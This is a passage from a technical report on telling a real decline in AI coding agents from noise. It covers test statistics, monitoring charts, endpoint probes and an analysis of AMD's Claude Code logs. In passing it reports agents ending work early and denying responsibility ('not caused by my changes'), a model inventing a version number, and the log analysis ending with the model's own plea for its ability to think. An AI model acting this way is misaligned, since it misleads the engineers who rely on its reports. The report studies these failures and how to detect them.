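Real shifts are usually smaller than the one in the table. Pinna and colleagues compared early and late periods for each agent and found that the share of new features rose by 9.8 percentage points for Devin and 8.1 for Copilot, and fell by 5.7 for Codex. Claude Code had the largest shift, with features up 18.4 points and documentation down 23.0, but this is based on only 139 pull requests. At the acceptance rates above, moving 18.4% of the work from documentation to features would lower the overall acceptance rate by about three points, which could make an unchanged agent look slightly worse but would not explain a large drop.

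The categories also have to suit the company's work. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026) found clear differences in acceptance between types of task in Android projects, but no significant differences in iOS projects. Tasks within a category can also become harder, for instance when engineers move from adding a button to redesigning the checkout. Projects may review documentation less strictly, which would make its higher acceptance rate weak evidence of how well agents write it.

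A change in who uses an agent, or how they use it, can have the same effect as a change in tasks. Suppose a company's novices reach verified success in 15% of sessions and its other engineers in 30%, roughly as in Anthropic's data on Claude Code. If novices went from 10% to 40% of sessions, the company's success rate would fall from 28.5% to 24%, even though the agent hadn't changed. Experienced users also change their habits. Tibo found that the length of Codex sessions stayed fairly steady while people connected more external tools, and advised them to keep their setups small. Each connected tool adds its description to the context, and the 20 in Gamage's test added about 10,000 tokens before the agent had done any work.

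## How can a real decline be told from noise?

An agent's success rate also varies when the agent, the tasks and the engineers all stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the same model had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it looked in a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. After "Let me check", it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

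This happened at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. In practice, small rounding errors vary with the hardware and the other requests a server is handling, and they can change which token ranks highest. Once that happens, every later step builds on different text.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two harnesses, at two temperatures each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier.

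Newer agents' scores also vary between runs, some much less than others. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), five repeats with Claude Code gave pass rates between 67.1% and 71.9%. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 in the grade of Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but they are enough to show that the 0.001 gap between the grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 can't be distinguished from noise.

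The total number of tasks passed can stay steady even when many individual results change. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two sets of first attempts that should have been identical, because the experiment's only difference came after a failed first attempt. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. With a second model, the result differed for 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The share of tasks that change result between two identical runs, *f*, therefore measures the noise in a score. On *N* fixed tasks, the score's standard deviation is √(*f*/(2*N*)). If *f* is 12%, the standard deviation is 1.1 points for 500 tasks and 2.4 points for 100. A company can measure *f* for its own agent by running its tasks twice without changing anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*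 (2026) recommends measuring the spread locally like this because published figures apply only to similar tasks, models and conditions.

Process measures are also noisy. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents attempted each of 27 tasks ten times on a cleaner version of the code and ten times on a messier one. Even with that many runs, a difference of about 10% on a single task could be noise.

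### A fixed task set from the company's own work

Live work changes from month to month, so a company needs a fixed set of tasks with known correct results, which it reruns to compare an agent's current and past performance. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with the request and the checks that define an acceptable result. The company should run the set on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instruction files, skills or hooks (scripts that the harness triggers automatically). After an incident, the responsible team adds a task based on it.

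The subscription bug would make a good task once the accountant has found the error. The company would save the code from before the fix, the engineer's original request, and new tests that check when customers in California and Tokyo lose access. Those tests must fail on the old code and on the faulty patch, and pass on the corrected version. Someone should also confirm that a different but equally correct fix passes them.

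As with replayed incidents, the agent must not be able to find the answer in later commits or the company wiki, or read the tests. Engineers can also tune the system prompt to these tasks, which raises the score without making the agent better at other work. Keeping some tasks out of tuning makes this visible.

The set should run on the configuration that engineers use, with the same harness version, system prompt, tools, permissions and reasoning setting. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) cites Terminal-Bench 2.1 results in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Opus 4.7's by 2.8. The tasks should also include long and resumed sessions. Otherwise the set would miss faults like the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour without activity.

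Tasks go out of date as the codebase changes and agents improve. The score can't show improvement in an agent that already passes every task, or decline in one that already fails them all. When a company replaces tasks, it can run the same agent version on the old and new sets so it doesn't mistake a harder set for a worse agent.

Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks are enough to catch a serious breakage. But if a team runs 50 tasks once before and once after a change, and a quarter of them switch between passing and failing, it can reliably detect only a drop in the pass rate of about 20 percentage points or more.

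### How many tasks does it take?

The evaluation that led Anthropic to withdraw its word limit showed a drop of 3%. Suppose a company wants to detect a fall of that size, from 80% to 77%. It accepts a total 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% *power*). Under the normal distribution, these two requirements correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84.

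```
different tasks before and after:
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²
  ≈ 2,900 runs on each side

same tasks before and after, 8% of which change result:
n = (1.96 × √0.08 + 0.84 × √(0.08 − 0.03²))² / 0.03²
  ≈ 700 tasks
```

The second calculation assumes that 5.5% of tasks get worse and 2.5% get better. It requires about a quarter as many runs because it compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

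The 8% may be too low. Even identical runs in *WatchPoint* gave different results on about 12% of tasks, and that rate would raise the number of tasks needed from 700 to about 1,000.

| Fall from 80% | Different tasks (runs on each side) | Same tasks, 8% change result | Same tasks, 12% change result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 6,300 | 9,400 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 250 | 370 |

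A company with fewer tasks can run each one several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of the full 500-task benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Repeated runs reduce the noise on those tasks but don't measure how the agent performs on tasks outside the set.

### McNemar's test

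Suppose the company runs 700 tasks before and after a harness update:

| | After: pass | After: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: pass | 521 | 39 | 560 |
| Before: fail | 17 | 123 | 140 |
| Total | 538 | 162 | 700 |

The success rate has fallen from 80% to 76.9%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 644 tasks with the same result both times and looks only at the 56 that changed. If the update made no difference, each of these was as likely to get better as to get worse, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

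```
(39 − 17)² / (39 + 17) = 8.6
```

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 0.3% of the time, so the company has good evidence of a decline. If it had compared only the two totals, as though they came from different tasks, it would have calculated a probability of 15% and probably dismissed the fall as noise.

A poorly chosen baseline can make noise look like a decline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. A company that used such a run as its baseline would see an apparent decline in most later runs, because the baseline's high score was partly luck.

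*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. This exact, one-sided version calculates the probability of getting at least 39 heads in 56 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.2%. A one-sided test detects declines more readily but isn't designed to detect improvements.

A company may have separate task sets for, say, billing, the website and database migrations. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results:

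| Method | How it works | What it detects best |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | Adds up the changed results as if they came from one set | A small decline everywhere |
| Maximum drop | Takes the set with the clearest decline and simulates how often chance would produce one as clear | A decline confined to one set |
| Fisher's method | Combines the probabilities from the separate tests | A mixture of the two |

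They flag a decline if any of the three gives a probability below 5%. The false-alarm rate could therefore reach 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations.

They tried this on several versions of Llama and Mistral models with up to 25,282 benchmark questions. Four changes that should have been harmless, such as different hardware, each switched 1.3% to 2.8% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and the tests flagged none of these changes. The tests did flag a 0.79-point drop in accuracy in one compressed version, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00002.

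The smallest decline that Kübler and colleagues highlight is 0.29 points, with a pooled probability of 2.5%. Their rule also flags a drop of only 0.11 points in another version, based on the maximum-drop test and Fisher's method. These two results are much weaker evidence than the first result. The study made 17 such comparisons, so one or two false alarms would not be surprising.

Coding agents vary too much for this level of sensitivity. In the comparison with the 0.29-point drop, about 4% of answers changed between right and wrong. If 12% of results change, as in *WatchPoint*, a one-sided test would need about 80,000 tasks to detect a 0.3-point drop.

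### Running only part of the set

Even 700 tasks are expensive to run after every change. One run of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks used between 335 million and 945 million tokens in the data analysed by Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. Their method chooses a small subset of tasks to represent the rest:

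1. Group the tasks by how many times the agent passed them in earlier full runs.
2. Remove words such as "passed" from the trajectories, because they reveal the result.
3. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar behaviour gives similar numbers.
4. From each group, choose the tasks whose trajectories are closest to the group's average.

Ayyad and colleagues used earlier runs to select the tasks and later runs to test the selection. A subset of 10% cut token use from 3.44 billion to 345 million over six full runs. The success rate on the subset typically differed from the rate on the full set by about 4 points, and by about 9 points in the worst case. A random sample from the same groups was only slightly less accurate on average, but an unlucky draw could be off by 15 or 16 points. With 30% of the tasks, the random sample was about as accurate on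 average as the more elaborate method.

These figures measure how well the subset estimates the full set's success rate, not how well it detects a decline. A subset that always scored 4 points too high would still show a fall correctly, because the error would be the same before and after. Ayyad and colleagues don't report how constant the error is. However, fewer tasks always mean more noise. If 12% of results change, a set of 1,000 tasks can detect a fall of 3 points, while a subset of 100 can detect only a fall of about 9 points.

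Other methods select tasks that are sensitive to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a 12,032-question benchmark ten times with some added randomness and found 5,604 questions whose result never varied. The remaining questions, roughly half the benchmark, accounted for 86% to 89% of the results that changed in two compressed versions of the model. Conn looked for coding tasks on which a single run is informative about the agent's overall ability. Only 22 of 113 tasks met his standard when he gave partial credit for the share of new tests passed, and 11 when he counted each run as a pass or a fail.

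Conn's own use of the method shows that scores on a small set are still noisy. After he revised an agent's instructions, its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, which could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.33). The cost of an evaluation fell from $4.18 to $1.75, a much clearer change (*p* = 0.008).

A set of only sensitive tasks is a poor measure of overall accuracy. It may also leave out easy tasks, which are useful for spotting a broken tool because the agent normally passes them. Ayyad and colleagues suggest running the full set regularly, such as once a week, and a subset for changes in between. They recommend another full run after any major change to the harness, because the old trajectories may no longer represent how the agent works.

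### Watching continuously

Tests with a 5% false-alarm rate are designed to be run once, on a fixed amount of data. A company that runs a separate test every week on an unchanged agent has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks, and a 93% chance in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each week, instead of only the new data, lowers the risk, but ten equally spaced tests still give a false-alarm rate of about 19%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

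The opposite mistake is to judge each day on its own. A small decline may never produce a single alarming day. A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses this form of it to monitor groups of agents:

```
Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − δ),   starting from S₀ = 0
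```

Here *xₜ* is the day's result, μ₀ is the normal average and δ is an allowance for small deviations. The chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The `max` prevents a long run of good days from offsetting and hiding a later decline.

Suppose a company runs the same 100 tasks every day, and 20 normally fail. It wants to detect a rise to 23 failures, so it sets δ to half the difference, 1.5, and chooses a threshold of 10. Each day the chart adds the number of failures minus 21.5. In this invented series, the agent gets worse after day 5:

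| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 19 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| *S* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 |

The alarm comes on day 11, the sixth day of the decline. No single day had more than 24 failures, and an unchanged agent would have 24 or more on about one day in 13.

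### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. For the example above, if 12% of results change between identical runs, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold *h* | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 months | 4 days |
| 10 | Over 2 years | 7 days |
| 15 | 27 years | 11 days |

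Raising the threshold is a favourable trade because the delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Using the same tasks every day also shortens the delay. With a new set of 100 tasks each day, detection would take 16 days instead of 7 for the same protection against false alarms as in the middle row.

These averages assume that the company knows the normal failure rate exactly. If the true average is 20.5 failures instead of 20, the time between false alarms in the middle row drops from over two years to about 200 days. An average estimated from twenty days of baseline data can be off by about half a failure. The calculation also assumes that the days are independent, but a server problem might affect several in a row. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that monitoring language models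 may require methods that allow each result to depend on earlier ones.

For live work, where every task is different, no method can avoid a long wait for small declines. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which studies when an agent should discard a stored routine that no longer works, gives a lower limit on the average delay:

```
runs needed ≈ ln(A) / D
D = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))
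```

*A* is the average number of runs between false alarms, *q₀* is the old success rate and *q₁* the new one. *D* measures how much evidence of the decline each run provides on average. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 runs, a fall from 80% to 77% takes at least 3,400 runs to detect. A fall to 70% takes about 330, and a fall to 60% about 90. At 1,000 changes a month, the fall to 77% would take more than three months to detect and the fall to 70% about ten days, even if the company could label every change correctly and immediately.

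### Tests that remain valid at every look

Tests based on *e-values* let a company compare the old and new versions of an agent task by task after a harness update, and stop as soon as the answer is clear. An e-value works like the balance of a gambler who bets that the agent has got worse. The balance starts at 1 and, if the agent hasn't got worse, doesn't grow on average.

In the earlier example, the company expected 68.75% of changed results (5.5 of every 8) to be for the worse, compared with 50% for an unchanged agent. Each task that gets worse therefore multiplies the balance by 0.6875/0.5 = 1.375, and each task that gets better multiplies it by 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625. If the agent hasn't changed, the two multipliers are equally likely, so their average is exactly 1.

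Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the balance *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the company can check after every task and stop when the balance reaches 20. The 39 worse and 17 better results give a balance of 1.375³⁹ × 0.625¹⁷, or about 84. If the decline is as large as expected, the balance reaches 20 after about 42 changed results on average, or roughly 520 tasks.

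The company needs new runs of both versions for this. If it reused one lucky baseline run, every later comparison would favour the old version, and the guarantee would no longer hold. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that companies already use such tests to decide whether to release software, and Li used them to detect changes in a judge.

A single e-value is less suitable for monitoring an agent indefinitely, because it tends to shrink while the agent's performance is stable. After 100 changed results it would typically be about 1/2,000, and a decline that began then would take about 150 changed results to detect instead of 42. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because it never falls below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions e-detectors, which extend e-values to changes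 that begin at an unknown time.

### Twenty metrics at once

A dashboard might track success rates for several types of task, along with token use, run length, failed commands and skipped tests. If a company tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, an unchanged agent has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, so with 20 metrics each probability must be below 0.25%. This makes each test less sensitive, and detecting the fall from 80% to 77% would take about 1,300 tasks instead of 700. Holm's method, which Ayyad and colleagues use to compare their selection methods, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of the 20 probabilities with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold.

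Cumulative-sum charts have the same problem. Twenty charts with the middle threshold in the table would together produce a false alarm about every six weeks. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 would lengthen that interval to well over a year, but the charts would detect the 3-point fall about three days later.

Many metrics move together, because a longer run usually has more tool calls and tokens. This makes both corrections stricter than necessary. A company can reduce the loss of sensitivity by choosing two or three metrics in advance to trigger alarms and using the rest only to investigate them. For example, a fall in the success rate on the fixed set might alert an engineer, who would then check whether the agents had also stopped running the tests. If the engineer searches all 20 metrics for anything unusual and finds a rise in failed commands, the rise is a reason to collect new data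 on failed commands before blaming the latest update.

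## Can an organisation detect drift in a model it does not run?

A company that sees a rise in failed commands may suspect that the vendor has changed the model. It can't inspect the vendor's servers, but it can send test requests to the model's *endpoint*, the network address where the vendor answers requests, and check whether the replies have changed. It can also search its own session logs for changes in how the agent works.

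### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the chosen token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these log probabilities to detect changes in a model cheaply.

They send the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests. The method therefore repeats the request, averages the values for each token, and compares the averages with those from an earlier period. In this invented example, a company makes ten requests in each month:

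| Possible first token | Average log probability in June | Average in August | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.60 (55%) | −0.75 (47%) | 0.15 |
| "It" | −1.20 (30%) | −1.02 (36%) | 0.18 |
| "Hello" | −2.90 (6%) | −3.17 (4%) | 0.27 |

The average difference is 0.20. A *permutation test* checks whether chance could explain this by repeatedly splitting the 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and recalculating the difference. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 0.20 or more, the model or the way the vendor runs it has probably changed.

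Counting the tokens themselves would be much less efficient. At the same error rates as in the previous section, a company would need about 600 replies from each month to detect that "X" had fallen from 55% to 47% of replies.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by training it a little further, adding noise to its weights or removing some of them. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

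| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better average accuracy. Log-probability tracking was clearly more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions could do so only when a sixteenth were removed. All three methods had trouble detecting a form of extra training that barely alters the weights.

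The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host.

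No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of the providers the researchers contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the study. In September 2025, OpenAI set a 16-token minimum for replies from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes this kind of probe more expensive.

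### Endpoints that return only text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for log probabilities by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. When only two tokens compete, the probability of the first is:

```
1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))
```

Here *d* is the gap between the two tokens' scores and *T* is the temperature. In an exact tie, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.05, the first token's share rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at 0.01. At low temperatures, a tiny change in the model can turn an even split into the same answer almost every time.

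To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later send each prompt three more times. If a prompt's top two answers are still equally likely, its three replies will all match about a quarter of the time. All five prompts would give matching replies in about one check in 1,000.

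On an extended version of the same benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. A search of 131 live endpoints found at least one border input for about three-quarters of them. The researchers then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched an entry in a public changelog, which showed that the provider Together AI had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

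These results don't cover the models that companies typically use for coding agents, because the researchers excluded endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

Other tests compare an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model instead of with its own past, so they can reveal that a provider served the wrong model from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends ordinary prompts to the endpoint and collects one reply to each. The test generates many replies to the same prompts with the trusted copy and scores every reply by how unlikely its tokens are under that copy. For each prompt, it then ranks the endpoint's reply among the copy's replies. If the models are the same, the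 ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, so too many ranks near one end mean that the models differ.

A dishonest provider can't easily recognise this test and switch to the right model for it, because the prompts look like normal traffic. But the test requires a local copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a trusted endpoint, such as the model developer's own. It sends each of 12 prompts 50 times to the endpoint under test and compares each answer's frequency with the probabilities from the trusted endpoint.

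| Method | What the endpoint must return | What else the company needs | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Earlier replies | 10 to 24 |
| Border inputs | The first token | Earlier replies | 15 |
| Rank-based test | Ordinary replies | Its own copy of the model | About 100 |
| Ventor-QTest's repeated prompts | One-token replies | A trusted endpoint with log probabilities | 600 |

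The request counts don't measure efficiency, because the methods detect different things with different reliability.

Comparing a model with a trusted copy can also lead to unfair accusations. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that honest providers run the same model with different settings, each of which shifts the text a little. A fair test has to accept all of these versions and still reject a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can reject an honest provider for similar reasons. It instead compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, because small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice.

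### Why a detected change may not be a decline

A probe can show that an endpoint's replies have changed, but not that the model has got worse. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in how the provider converts text to tokens.

Wu and colleagues compared a DeepSeek model at six outside providers with the developer's own endpoint. All six differed from it, but how much they differed had little relation to their accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions.

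Long agent tasks may be more vulnerable to a provider's occasional deviations. DigitalOcean had the largest of these. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, it passed 82.6% of the tasks that involved the least exposure to the model and 13.6% of those that involved the most. But much of that gap could arise because longer tasks are harder with any provider, and DigitalOcean's disadvantage didn't grow steadily with task length. Wu and colleagues also ran the probes and the benchmark at different times. An alarm from a probe is therefore a reason to run the company's fixed task set.

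Probes can also miss real faults. When Anthropic's misrouting bug began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Hourly probes would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server in a day (1 − 0.992²⁴), and the average score of the 24 replies would hardly have moved. Because the routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, one customer's probes might have reached healthy servers while another customer's agent kept reaching faulty ones.

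This method cannot detect changes to the harness, because a probe goes straight to the endpoint and bypasses the harness's system prompt, default settings and handling of long conversations. Anthropic states that the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 did not affect its API, which such a probe would test. Even a perfect probe would therefore have detected no change while Claude Code was getting worse.

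Even a probe that used the harness's new reasoning setting might not have helped. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents a test for detecting swapped models from their text alone, reports that changing the reasoning effort leaves only a weak trace in the text.

Session logs have nearly the opposite strengths:

| Change | Endpoint probe | Session logs |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor serves another model under the same name | Likely to detect it | Reveal it if the agent works differently |
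| A fault affects 1% of requests | Usually misses it | May show extra errors and retries in the affected sessions |
| The harness lowers the reasoning effort | Misses it | May show fewer reads or checks |
| Engineers give the agent different work | Correctly shows no change | May look like drift |

If the logs change and a sensitive probe doesn't, the company should look first at the harness, the tasks and its own settings.

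### What AMD's session logs showed

Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director who dated Claude Code's decline to February, published the best-known analysis of this kind. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she filed it (issue 42796) on Claude Code's public GitHub page on 2 April 2026. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data work to Ben Vanik, who posted the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

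It covers 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The files date from 30 January to 1 April and come mostly from work on a compiler called IREE. Its main measure is reads per edit, the number of times the agent read a file divided by the number of times it edited one. The subscription run had three reads and three edits, so its ratio was 1.

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
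|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The team also wrote a hook that searched the agent's messages for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". A match blocked the agent from ending its turn and prompted it to continue. According to the analysis, the hook never fired before 8 March and then fired 173 times in 17 days.

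Vanik attributes the drop in quality to a reduction in the model's reasoning. Claude Code's logs attach a coded signature to each block of reasoning, and the signature's length has a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the text. Vanik used this to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Between 5 and 12 March, the reasoning text also disappeared from the logs, and Vanik links the drop in quality to this disappearance.

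### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, rejected that link. He said the March change hid the reasoning from the display without affecting how much the model reasoned. Locally stored transcripts would also lack the hidden text, so a model's analysis of them might wrongly indicate that the reasoning had stopped.

This answers the argument about the missing text, but it doesn't explain the fall in reads per edit, which was measured by counting actions, or the shorter reasoning in February, when the text was still visible.

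The first fall is especially hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later account, because reads per edit had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes Anthropic confirmed.

Cherny offered two explanations for the shorter reasoning in February. One was the move to medium effort, but he dated that to 3 March, which is too late. The other, which fits the timing better, was that Claude Code began to use "adaptive thinking" by default on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 arrived. With adaptive thinking, the model sets how long it reasons at each turn. Cherny wrote that this generally worked better than a fixed allowance, and the postmortem doesn't list it as a cause.

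bcherny later found a problem with it in five transcripts of another user's sessions. He wrote that the turns in which the model invented facts, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Effort was set to high throughout. His team was still investigating, and five transcripts can't show how common the problem was or whether it affected AMD.

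Claude Code had a setting that turned off adaptive thinking, so a company could test the explanation for itself. It could run the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off, using the same model and harness version, and compare reads per edit and accuracy.

### Weaknesses in the log analysis

The early period is a poor baseline. Vanik had lost most of his January logs, and the analysis's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. In the weekly figures, the ratio was already falling fast during the supposedly good period, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the next week and 5.2 in the week after. A new model also launched in the middle of the baseline, which makes it even harder to say what was normal.

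The ratio of reads to edits can also fall either because reads become less frequent or because edits become more frequent. Between the first and third periods, reads fell from 46.5% to 31.0% of tool calls, and edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. If only the share of reads had changed, the ratio would have dropped to 4.4, not 2.0. More than half of the fall therefore came from more frequent editing, which could mean careless work or a shift from investigating code to writing it.

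The work did change. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler, and by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. The analysis reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model, but its February figures can't be complete, because they include 5,608 user prompts and only 1,498 requests, and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

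The hook's counts for the two periods aren't comparable, because the team added each phrase after an incident and the hook couldn't have caught anything before someone wrote it. A search of the older transcripts for the same phrases would have fixed this, but the analysis doesn't mention one. Some of the phrases, such as "known issue" and "next session", also have innocent uses.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under study, wrote the analysis and ended it with a plea for its ability to think. The model could still have counted tool calls correctly, but the results need checking. The analysis gives a total of 173 for the hook, but its daily counts add up to 176 and its five categories add up to 149.

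Finally, all the data come from one team. TechRadar reports that Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but they shared an employer and probably many habits. The logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed in these projects but weaker evidence of the cause, and they do not directly measure how many of its patches were wrong.

### Do behavioural measures warn of failures or accompany them?

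Vanik's analysis proposes the hook's firing rate as a "leading indicator" that a vendor could monitor across all its users. The firing rate is a poor candidate because the team built the hook from failures that had already happened. Reads per edit is a better candidate. It had fallen sharply by the week of 16 February, about three weeks before the first independent report of worse quality, which the analysis dates to 8 March.

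That doesn't prove the measure gave a warning. The analysis calculated it after everyone already believed that quality had dropped, and nobody recorded when the agent began to write more faulty code. People may have taken three weeks to notice. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, one commenter understood from the GitHub thread that the team had to recheck everything it had shipped in the past month and a half. If that second-hand account is right, faulty work may have begun at about the same time as the fall in reads.

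A measure that changes when accuracy does can still be useful, because a company can calculate it the same day. Reverts, repairs and incidents take weeks to appear, and the vendor's explanation can take as long. Anthropic published its postmortem about seven weeks after the first of its three changes, as a consultancy's chief technology officer pointed out to LeadDev.

Large changes in behaviour also take few runs to detect. If reads per edit vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4, a company would need fewer than 20 runs on each side of the change to detect a fall from 6.6 to 2.8, and about 250 to detect a fall of 1. Detecting a 3-point fall in accuracy on live work takes 2,900. But needing fewer runs is useful only if the behaviour is connected with accuracy, and the earlier comparisons of agents with equal success rates show that habits can differ widely without affecting results.

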